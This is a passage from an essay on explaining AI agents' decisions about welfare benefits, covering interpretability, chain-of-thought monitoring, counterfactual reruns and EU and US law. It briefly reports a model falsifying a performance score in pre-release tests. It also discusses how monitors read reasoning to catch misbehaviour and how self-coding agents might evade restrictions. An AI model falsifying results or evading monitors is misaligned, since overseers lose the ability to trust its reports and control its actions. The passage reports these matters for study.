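In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three other models. The models represented numbers as points on a helix and seemed to add them by a procedure like turning the hands of a clock.

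A model may be unable to describe much of its own processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that it can put into words. A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. They measured how a small change in that state would affect the final layer, from which the model picks its words:

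J = average of (change in the final state ÷ small change in the state at this layer)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. J, combined with the model's vocabulary, shows which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call the states this method identifies the "J-space".

They then altered those states to see whether anything changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. So the J-space was part of the calculation that produced the answer.

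However, it accounted for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. If classifying a bank transfer as "wages" works like judging the tone of a review, the benefit agent may do it by a process it can't report. That is a guess, since the experiments did not involve benefit decisions.

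Reading the J-space could help auditors. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, and the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false numbers. But the method is approximate and works best for concepts that fit in a single word. An auditor who searched the benefit agent's J-space for "disabled" and found nothing could not rule out that the claimant's disability influenced the decision. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

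### What an incomplete chain of thought is good for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival AI companies and other organisations, calls chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the case for it, which is that current models reason in ordinary language and need to write out their steps for hard enough tasks. A monitor can therefore read those steps and look for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor only needs enough information to notice a problem, not a complete account.

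METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports this with a harder version of the hint test. METR gave models clues to the answers of maths problems they could not solve. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to work them out in writing. Among 21,272 responses that used such clues, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector that read only the problem and the model's response caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly classified 96.2% of the others as not using one.

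These results suggest that the benefit agent's chain of thought would usually show any complicated work, such as adding up a year of transfers and comparing the total with an earnings limit. They are less reassuring about prejudice, because a model can react to a foreign name or clumsy English without writing out any steps, and METR found that models often failed to mention simple clues. Its detector caught most of those cases, but it is probably easier to spot a copied answer to an impossible maths problem than to tell which of several plausible facts swayed a decision about benefits.

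In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments, chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other tests of faithfulness, for example because the model's answer changed when the researchers deleted the reasoning. The researchers also generated many explanations for the same question. With 16 attempts, one model's chance of mentioning the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in metadata.

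This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that chains of thought are worthless. It doesn't help the claimant much, though, because the office sends her only one letter, not 16, and a letter that omits the deciding reason leads her to appeal on the wrong grounds, whether it is called false or incomplete.

People may not always be able to read models' reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* warns that changes in training could make their written reasoning less informative, and that new designs could let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

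### People misreport their reasons too

Caseworkers don't always know why they decided something either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered. The experiment is much like the hint test, but with people instead of models.

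In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

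These experiments give good reason not to assume that a letter of reasons is true because a human signed it. But they involved quick choices about stockings and faces, and a caseworker who spends an hour on a file and takes notes as she goes may explain her decision more accurately. A tribunal can also question her, and she may remember something that isn't in the letter. If the tribunal questions an agent weeks later, the agent will usually have only the saved text, so it will write a new explanation instead of remembering the decision.

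Scale matters more, because one agent may write every letter. If it writes a million and 3% of them leave out the deciding reason, 30,000 people will be answering the wrong accusation. Those letters may all leave out the same reason, such as the agent's distrust of claimants who write poor English, and no single letter would reveal it. A tribunal that reads hundreds of similar letters might even take their consistency as a sign of care.

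The office can test an agent's stated reasons by changing one fact in the file and having the agent decide again, with no memory of the first decision, as often as it likes. It can't do this with a caseworker, who would remember the file.

### Rerunning the case with one fact changed

The office can check some of the letter's claims without knowing the agent's reasoning. A caseworker can look up whether £400 arrived each month and ask who sent it.

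The office can test whether the transfers affected the agent's decision by running the case again without them. This resembles a counterfactual explanation of a scoring model, but it takes many runs because an agent can decide the same case differently each time. In this invented example, the office gives the agent a fixed copy of the file and no access to the live payment system, then runs the case 20 times with the transfers and 20 times without them.

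| Version of the file | Runs in which the agent stops the benefit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| Without the transfers | 17 of 20 |
| Without the night-shift message | 5 of 20 |
| Without either | 1 of 20 |

The letter gives the transfers as the reason for the decision, but removing them makes almost no difference. The main reason was the message, and the claimant should be told about it so she can explain that she was looking after her mother that night. Removing both facts together is also useful, because if each had been enough on its own to stop the benefit, removing them one at a time would have changed nothing, and the office might have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

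Asking the agent what would have changed its decision can't replace this test, because the answer is another explanation by the agent. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that language models can't reliably identify the smallest change that would alter their own answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats supporting a decision with the right facts and knowing what would change it as separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

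The same method can test for discrimination across many cases. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma 3 12B decided 1,500 loan applications twice, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black one. It approved 27.27% of applications with the white name and 27.13% with the Black one. The name changed the outcome of 22 applications, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. 22 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 83% of the time, so the test gives no sign that the model favoured either group.

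That is good news about race, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the same model on different loan applications and found hidden effects of gender, formal writing and proficiency in English. The average could also hide unfairness to individuals. Each of the 22 applicants might have received a different answer under another name. Some of those changes may have been random, and the lender would have to rerun the applicants' files several times to find out.

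With a fixed file, the office can test how the agent judges evidence but not how it searches for it. To test both, the office could let the agent repeat the whole investigation with a different name on the claim, then compare which accounts it opens and what it decides. *AgentFairBench* (2026) includes a more limited version of this test for loans and emergency care, in which the model may ask for one more piece of information before it gives a provisional decision.

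Tests that use edited files also have limits. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used altered CVs to audit models that screen job applicants, and it warns that the results don't certify any model as fair. It covered 572 CVs in English and did not test the effects of disability or religion. It recommends audits with real applicants' data, repeated after every update. A test of the welfare office's agent last month may therefore not apply to this month's letters. The office can rerun an old decision only if it has kept the evidence and still has access to the same version of the model.

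At 80 runs per claim, testing the letters for all 58,500 claims that the agent flagged would take 4.68 million runs. Testing a random sample of 200 would take only 16,000, and the office could add any claim that someone appeals. If the test shows that a letter gave the wrong reason, the office should withdraw it, temporarily restore the benefit and have a caseworker decide the claim from the original records. If the agent wrote a new letter instead, that explanation would need testing too.

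## What the law requires in late 2026

The main European and American laws on automated decisions give many people a right to some kind of explanation, and often a right to have a person look at the decision. They don't require the welfare office to rerun its agent's cases and withdraw every letter that gives the wrong reason, though it could do so. The claimant's rights depend on where she lives and how much a caseworker had to do with the decision. They can also depend on the date, because several of these laws are new or delayed.

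### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

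An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the fraud flags against several drivers, but in 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

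Companies could also avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and said that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

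The court did not define "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank that regularly lends to people with poor scores after talking to them would have a better argument that its staff make the decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly avoided the problem by leaving the word "solely" out of *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The act covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, including benefits. The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

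Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 files before choosing one. In the EU, the employer could argue that a person rejected the other 19, so Article 22 doesn't cover them. The 180 applicants whose files she never opened would have a much stronger claim that the software alone rejected them. In Colorado, all 199 rejected applicants could probably rely on the act, because the ranking determined whose files she read.

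Colorado's test excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, unless they also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A summary of a claimant's bank records could decide her case if it left out that the transfers came from her sister, even though the agent that wrote it might seem to qualify for this exclusion. The state's attorney general may adopt rules with examples and presumptions to clarify what "materially influence" covers.

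According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the act on 1 May and the House gave its final approval on 9 May. The act replaces a 2024 AI law that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged in court. To stop the duties that begin in 2027, xAI would have to challenge the new act.

### What the organisation must explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that the credit agency had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

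According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data, which would be a kind of counterfactual explanation.

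The words "actually applied" mean that a clear and plausible letter would fail this test if it gave reasons the AI agent had not used. But the case was about a credit assessment, and it leaves open what happens when an organisation can't find out which principles its software applied. On a strict reading, the organisation would not be allowed to use such software for these decisions.

The court also limited when companies can withhold information as a trade secret. A company that wants to do so must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Colorado's act lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something, and does not provide for anyone to weigh the two interests.

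For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the commentary allows more than one benchmark for picking reasons from a scorecard, so a lender could lawfully give either of two different lists for the same refusal. A lender may also write just "length of residence", without explaining how or why this counted against her.

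Colorado's notice may contain even less, because the act doesn't expressly require the reasons for the decision. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what was decided and what role the software played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the software's name and the types and sources of personal data it used. A welfare office might therefore try to comply by writing, "We stopped your benefit. An automated system reviewed your account and recommended this."

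That letter would not help the claimant much. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and could require more detail. The 2024 act that Colorado replaced required organisations to state the principal reasons.

### Which AI Act duties moved

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's third annex. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The annex includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit, or help public authorities grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

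Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a claimant could use it even if a caseworker had carefully considered the agent's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

She may not be able to use it yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems in this annex from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date of adoption. The delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of those who build and use them, including human oversight under Article 14.

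Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not appear to cover it. On its face, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could reply that the annex already lists the high-risk systems, and that legislators would have included Article 86 in the postponement if they had wanted to delay her right. Until a court settles this, she should base her request on both Article 86 and the GDPR.

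### When a person must be involved

Organisations that rely on the contract or consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

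These rules generally do not require a person to approve each decision. The office might comply with Article 14 by having a trained caseworker monitor the agent and intervene when something looks wrong, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". It is unclear whether a caseworker could effectively oversee thousands of decisions a day this way.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more specific rights. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so they don't have to prove that software decided alone. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including its logic and risks, hear the consumer's view and, if asked, review the decision. Each EU country implements the directive through its own laws, and it generally doesn't cover loans above €100,000.

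The UK loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have not needed one of the three exceptions to let software make most kinds of significant decision alone. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

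Under the UK act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the act, reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. A caseworker who reads only the agent's summary would not meet that standard.

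Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with California's privacy regulations by 1 January 2027. People can ask how the technology processed their data and, with some exceptions, opt out of its use. For example, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they cover larger private businesses, not a state welfare office.

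| Law | When a person gets involved | What the law or guidance expects of that person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, if the organisation relies on contract or consent | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use, from December 2027 | Competence, training and authority; awareness of automation bias |
| Consumer Credit Directive | On request, after an assessment involving automated processing | To explain the assessment, listen to the consumer and review the decision |
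| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | On request, after a significant solely automated decision | To consider all the available data, with authority to disagree |
| California's regulations | Before the decision, if the business wants to avoid the rules | To know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | On request, after an adverse decision | Training and authority; to consider primary evidence and not default to the output |

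Under most of these laws, a person becomes involved only after the decision has taken effect. Article 22 is stronger when none of its exceptions applies, because the organisation must then have a person make the decision.

Colorado's definition of human review is the most demanding on paper. The reviewer must consider the available relevant evidence and know the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output. But the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a month could argue that reviewing every rejection on request would cost too much.

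These laws also have more requirements for the reviewer's training and authority than for her results. Experiments on human oversight suggest that a trained caseworker with full authority may still miss most of the agent's errors. The office could test whether she simply accepts the agent's output by giving her files whose correct answers it already knows, but Colorado's act doesn't require such a test.

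### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It also wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a bank that has enough staff to assess loans but prefers to use software.

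The campaign network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, seems to have shared these doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By May, the explanatory text again described a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

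The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of 22 June, still discussed whether an automated decision can be necessary under the contract exception when a person could make it. EU governments postponed agreement in June and adopted a negotiating position on 21 October.

Summaries of the Council's October position by the Society for Computers & Law and by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), list several changes to the GDPR but don't mention Article 22. This suggests that the Council does not want a major rewrite of Article 22, although a summary could easily leave out a small change to the contract exception. The existing Article 22 remains in force. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European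 Parliament has agreed its own position, and Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

Changes to the right of access could matter more to people seeking explanations. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends many similar requests only to cause harm. The Council's version is narrower than the Commission's proposal, which could let an employer refuse a request because a worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

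Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposed changes against four past cases for the European Trade Union Institute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes one in which six Uber drivers used access requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions. The researchers argue that the changes might make such a result harder for workers to get. A benefit claimant who asked for her data to prepare an appeal could face the same objection if the Commission's version became law.

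### What the claimant could demand

The claimant's legal position depends on the caseworker's role. The table shows how the EU and Colorado tests apply to three versions of her case, assuming that the Colorado act covers the welfare office, which is not certain.

| What the caseworker did | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent stopped the benefit | Applies | Applies |
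| Signed 200 stop orders in a morning | Probably applies, because her involvement was a token gesture | Applies |
| Read the bank records, called the claimant and then decided | Probably does not apply | Applies if the agent's output still affected the outcome |

In the EU, an office could let the agent decide alone only if a law authorised automated decisions of this kind and protected the claimant's rights. The office couldn't rely on a contract, because it has none with her, or on her consent, because she can't freely consent if she might lose the benefit by refusing. Without such a law, the office would have acted unlawfully even if she had undeclared income.

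Such a law would have to contain suitable safeguards, but the minimum rights listed in Article 22, including human intervention, apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. Her right to insist on a caseworker would therefore depend partly on the national law.

The agent chooses its own evidence, so it might read her messages and use something about her disability. The stricter rules on sensitive data would then apply, and the office would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A bank that uses a fixed list of inputs can check in advance whether any of them is sensitive, but the office can't do so unless it limits what the agent may open.

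The claimant could also request an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the office would have to tell her which data the agent used and how. It could not mention only the £400 transfers if the night-shift message had changed the outcome. The court also suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. If the office reran the case without that message and the agent usually left her benefit unchanged, telling her so would be a good way to do this.

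The office would normally have a month to answer, and could take two more if the request was complex. The GDPR doesn't require it to keep paying her in the meantime, so any right to continued payments would have to come from national benefits law.

If a caseworker had properly investigated and made the decision herself, the claimant would have had a better review but might have a weaker right to an explanation. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, so it is unclear whether the guarantee extends to other decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act would fill this gap, but there is disagreement about whether it applies.

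In Colorado, the claimant would first have to show that the act covers her case. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and a state agency might deny that it does business. A private contractor running the agent would find that harder to deny. The act also excludes activities related to technologies used for fraud prevention, and the office could plausibly describe a search for undeclared income as fraud prevention. She could reply, also plausibly, that stopping her benefit was a decision about eligibility, which the act expressly covers.

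If she won those arguments, she could ask the office to correct inaccurate personal data. But the bank records are accurate, and the agent misclassified the transfers as wages. The office might call that classification an opinion or prediction, which the act doesn't require it to correct.

Human review would help the claimant more. The reviewer would have to consider the relevant primary evidence and couldn't rely only on the agent's summary. If the claimant provided her sister's messages or a shopping receipt, the reviewer should look at them.

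An American claimant may get stronger protection from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the state ends their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a hearing before the government ended a disability benefit that was not based on financial need. The invented claimant's benefit depends on her income, so her case looks more like *Goldberg*. A hearing before the payments stop would help her more than a review afterwards, and she wouldn't have to prove that an AI agent was involved.

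### Exceptions and remedies

These rules don't cover some important decisions. Colorado's act exempts most decisions by organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except employment decisions. Since HIPAA generally covers Medicaid programmes, a system like the one that cut Tammy Dobbs's care hours in Arkansas might be exempt. Patients would mostly get only a general notice that the organisation uses advanced technology.

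EU countries can restrict the right of access when this is necessary and proportionate to protect important public interests, including social security. A government could use such a restriction to keep some fraud-detection methods secret.

If an organisation violates someone's GDPR rights, that person can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation for the harm. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, so a welfare office may face less pressure than a bank.

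The process can also be slow. The Austrian customer already had a final court decision about the €10 contract when the enforcement dispute went to the EU's highest court. The Uber fine came six years after the drivers' complaint, which is longer than most people who have just lost their income could wait.

Colorado's act doesn't give people a new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the organisation usually has 60 days to fix it before enforcement action, but this period isn't required for knowing or repeated violations. For the first budget year, the General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

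People in Colorado can still sue under existing discrimination law, and an organisation can't defend itself by pointing out that software made the decision. A court can divide responsibility between the organisation and the developer according to how much each was at fault. Someone whose lender breaks Regulation B can sue the lender directly, which gives lenders a stronger reason to take their notices seriously.

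Colorado's and California's new rules do not cover criminal sentencing, so neither set of rules would give a defendant in Eric Loomis's position an explanation of his COMPAS score.

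## What an explainability requirement would ask of an agent

A legislature that found the existing rights to explanation and review too weak could write a rule for agents. It could ban fully autonomous agents or require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. It could also let the agent decide as long as the office can explain and reconsider the decision, or accept unexplained decisions if audits show good results. These rules protect the benefit claimant against different things, and a legislature could combine them.

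### Banning full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much control people give up to them. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between fixed paths, then how to use a tool, then which tools to use, when to use them and whether to continue. At the top, it also writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. Mitchell and colleagues call agents at this level "fully autonomous".

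"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, and finds no clear benefit in giving it up completely. Developers can block a less autonomous agent from, say, contacting outsiders, but an agent that can write its own code might get around any restriction. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

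*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. It gives twelve arguments against such systems, ranging from human extinction to job losses. In response to the complaint that people slow things down, the paper argues that removing them would leave them with no meaningful contribution to make. This argument concerns workers and is unlikely to persuade a claimant who has waited three months for a decision.

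Neither definition clearly covers the benefit agent. The office gives it a goal and a fixed set of tools, which puts it one level below the top of Mitchell's scale. It might meet her definition if the office let it write and run its own programs to analyse bank records without restricting what those programs could do. Both papers call for people to keep some control over less autonomous agents too, but Adewumi and colleagues leave the form of oversight to the developers and others involved in each use.

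A ban would therefore protect people from agents that escape their limits. Robodebt stayed within its limits and caused harm by doing what officials had set it up to do.

### Requiring a person's approval

The case for approval is that someone can refuse before the harm happens. The claimant doesn't have to understand her rights or have the energy to appeal, and there is a named person to hold responsible. Mitchell and colleagues say that human judgement remains essential for high-stakes decisions, and that people must be able to say "no" to a system.

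Reviewers may miss most of the errors, so an approval rule would have to require the office to test its caseworkers as well as collect their signatures.

### Requiring an explanation and a chance to contest it

Supporters of an explanation rule would let the agent's decision stand unless the claimant successfully challenges it, which she can do only if she learns enough about it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. This differs from telling her what to change next time or showing that the system as a whole is reliable.

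*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds an argument from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who held that having to give reasons disciplines officials. An office that must state in writing why it treats transfers from a claimant's sister as wages may notice that it has no good reason. The requirement could therefore prevent some bad decisions even if no claimant appealed.

The drawback is that the claimant has to find the error. She may be ill or unable to read the letter, and the explanation rule protects her less than it protects someone with a lawyer.

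### Accepting opacity and auditing the results

Under an audit rule, the office has to show that the agent is reliable, and the claimant doesn't have to prove anything. Supporters of the rule can point to how engineers normally judge a machine learning model. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, engineers measure the model's record on cases with known answers, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Experts do the testing, and the public relies on them.

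An audit based on test cases works only if new cases resemble them. A model can do very well in testing and then fail because the population has changed, or because it relied on a coincidence in the test data. The claimant also learns nothing about her own case from an audit.

### What regulators assume

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents undermine three assumptions regulators make about an organisation: that it can foresee and control the risks of the technology it uses, that people make its decisions, and that it can explain those decisions afterwards.

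The welfare office may be unable to satisfy any of these assumptions. The company that trained the model may know of weaknesses it never disclosed to the firm that built the agent, and neither company knows exactly how the office will use the agent. A judge assessing a careless official can imagine being in the official's position, but can't do the same with an agent. The agent's account of its reasons may also be false.

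Reed and colleagues still think the user should remain mainly responsible. They recount how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the authority's defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate.

They also identify a perverse incentive for an office to avoid monitoring its agent closely, since doing so collects evidence against the office, which could otherwise plausibly say it didn't know. An explanation rule would therefore have to make record-keeping compulsory, so that not knowing is itself a violation. Microsoft funded the research, although one of the main proposals, extending regulation to AI suppliers, would probably add to Microsoft's own duties.

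### Fixing the decision and keeping a record

To see what an explanation rule would require in practice, suppose the welfare office had to redesign its benefit agent to comply.

An explainability requirement would first have to define when the agent makes a decision, since the outcome can take shape over many steps. The simplest choice is to treat the order to stop a payment as the decision. The office would give the agent no access to the payment system and have it submit proposed orders to a separate program, which would reject any order without a complete record. This is ordinary access control, which a competent IT department could set up now. Reed and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that the agent's user must also restrict what it is technically able to do.

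New claims need a deadline as well. Otherwise the agent could leave someone without money by never finishing her case, and there would be no decision to explain.

The record should contain the agent's instructions, the exact model version, and a copy of every document the agent opened. It should also list every search, including those that found nothing. In the disabled claimant's case, the record might show that the agent never searched for her sister's name.

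Most of this is feasible now, but keeping the same model may be difficult. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found that a commercial model's answers to some legal questions changed between March and April 2026, although its name and version number stayed the same. To rerun an old case, an office would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep old versions, or would have to run an openly available model itself.

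The record also contains the claimant's private messages. The office should restrict who can read it, and delete it once the time for challenges has passed.

### Letting a written rule decide

The next step is to have the agent collect facts and ordinary software decide eligibility. Suppose the law requires the office to stop the benefit if undeclared wages exceed £150 a month. Wages from an approved work trial are exempt, unless the trial has lasted more than 12 weeks.

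Language models have struggled with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and it got 61 of 68 cases right. The seven errors were all wrongful refusals, and when they ran those cases ten times each, the model never gave the right answer. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrongful refusals to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April the model made mistakes in only about 1.5% of the cases, which shows that the accuracy an office measures before buying an agent may differ from the accuracy it gets later.

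In their alternative, a language model drafts the rules as code, experts check them, and a fixed program applies them. The program gave the expected answer in all 225 of the researchers' own test cases, but this is limited evidence because the expected answers come from the same formal rules that the program applies. The researchers also work for Aethis, the company that makes the program. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in nine legal tasks written by other people, on which the program was more accurate than three leading language models.

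The idea of writing rules as code is much older than language models. In 1986, researchers published a version of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. Coded rules always produce the same result from the same facts, and staff can inspect and correct the code. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) points out these advantages for rules written by a language model.

Writing the code is still a source of error. Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments by Georgetown University researchers with food assistance and Medicaid rules from seven American states. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a page on the same study, reports that language models converted policy into code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy was simple, and that people must review the output. The experiments used GPT-4o and other models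 of that period, so current models may do better. Experts have to check the code only when the rules change, but a mistake they miss affects everyone the faulty rule applies to, as happened to people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

### Getting the facts right

The coded rule gives a reliable result only if the agent enters accurate facts. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one way to control what the agent enters. Fixed software checked whether doctors' bills followed the fee rules. A language model then judged whether the doctor's notes supported each item on the bill, contradicted it or left out required information. If the model judged that the notes supported or contradicted an item, it had to quote them word for word, and the software discarded its verdict if the quotation wasn't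 in the notes.

They tried this design with four models on 36 invented cases and compared it with letting each model do the whole job in one step.

| Model | Correct, divided job | Correct, single step | Wrongly approved, divided job | Wrongly approved, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
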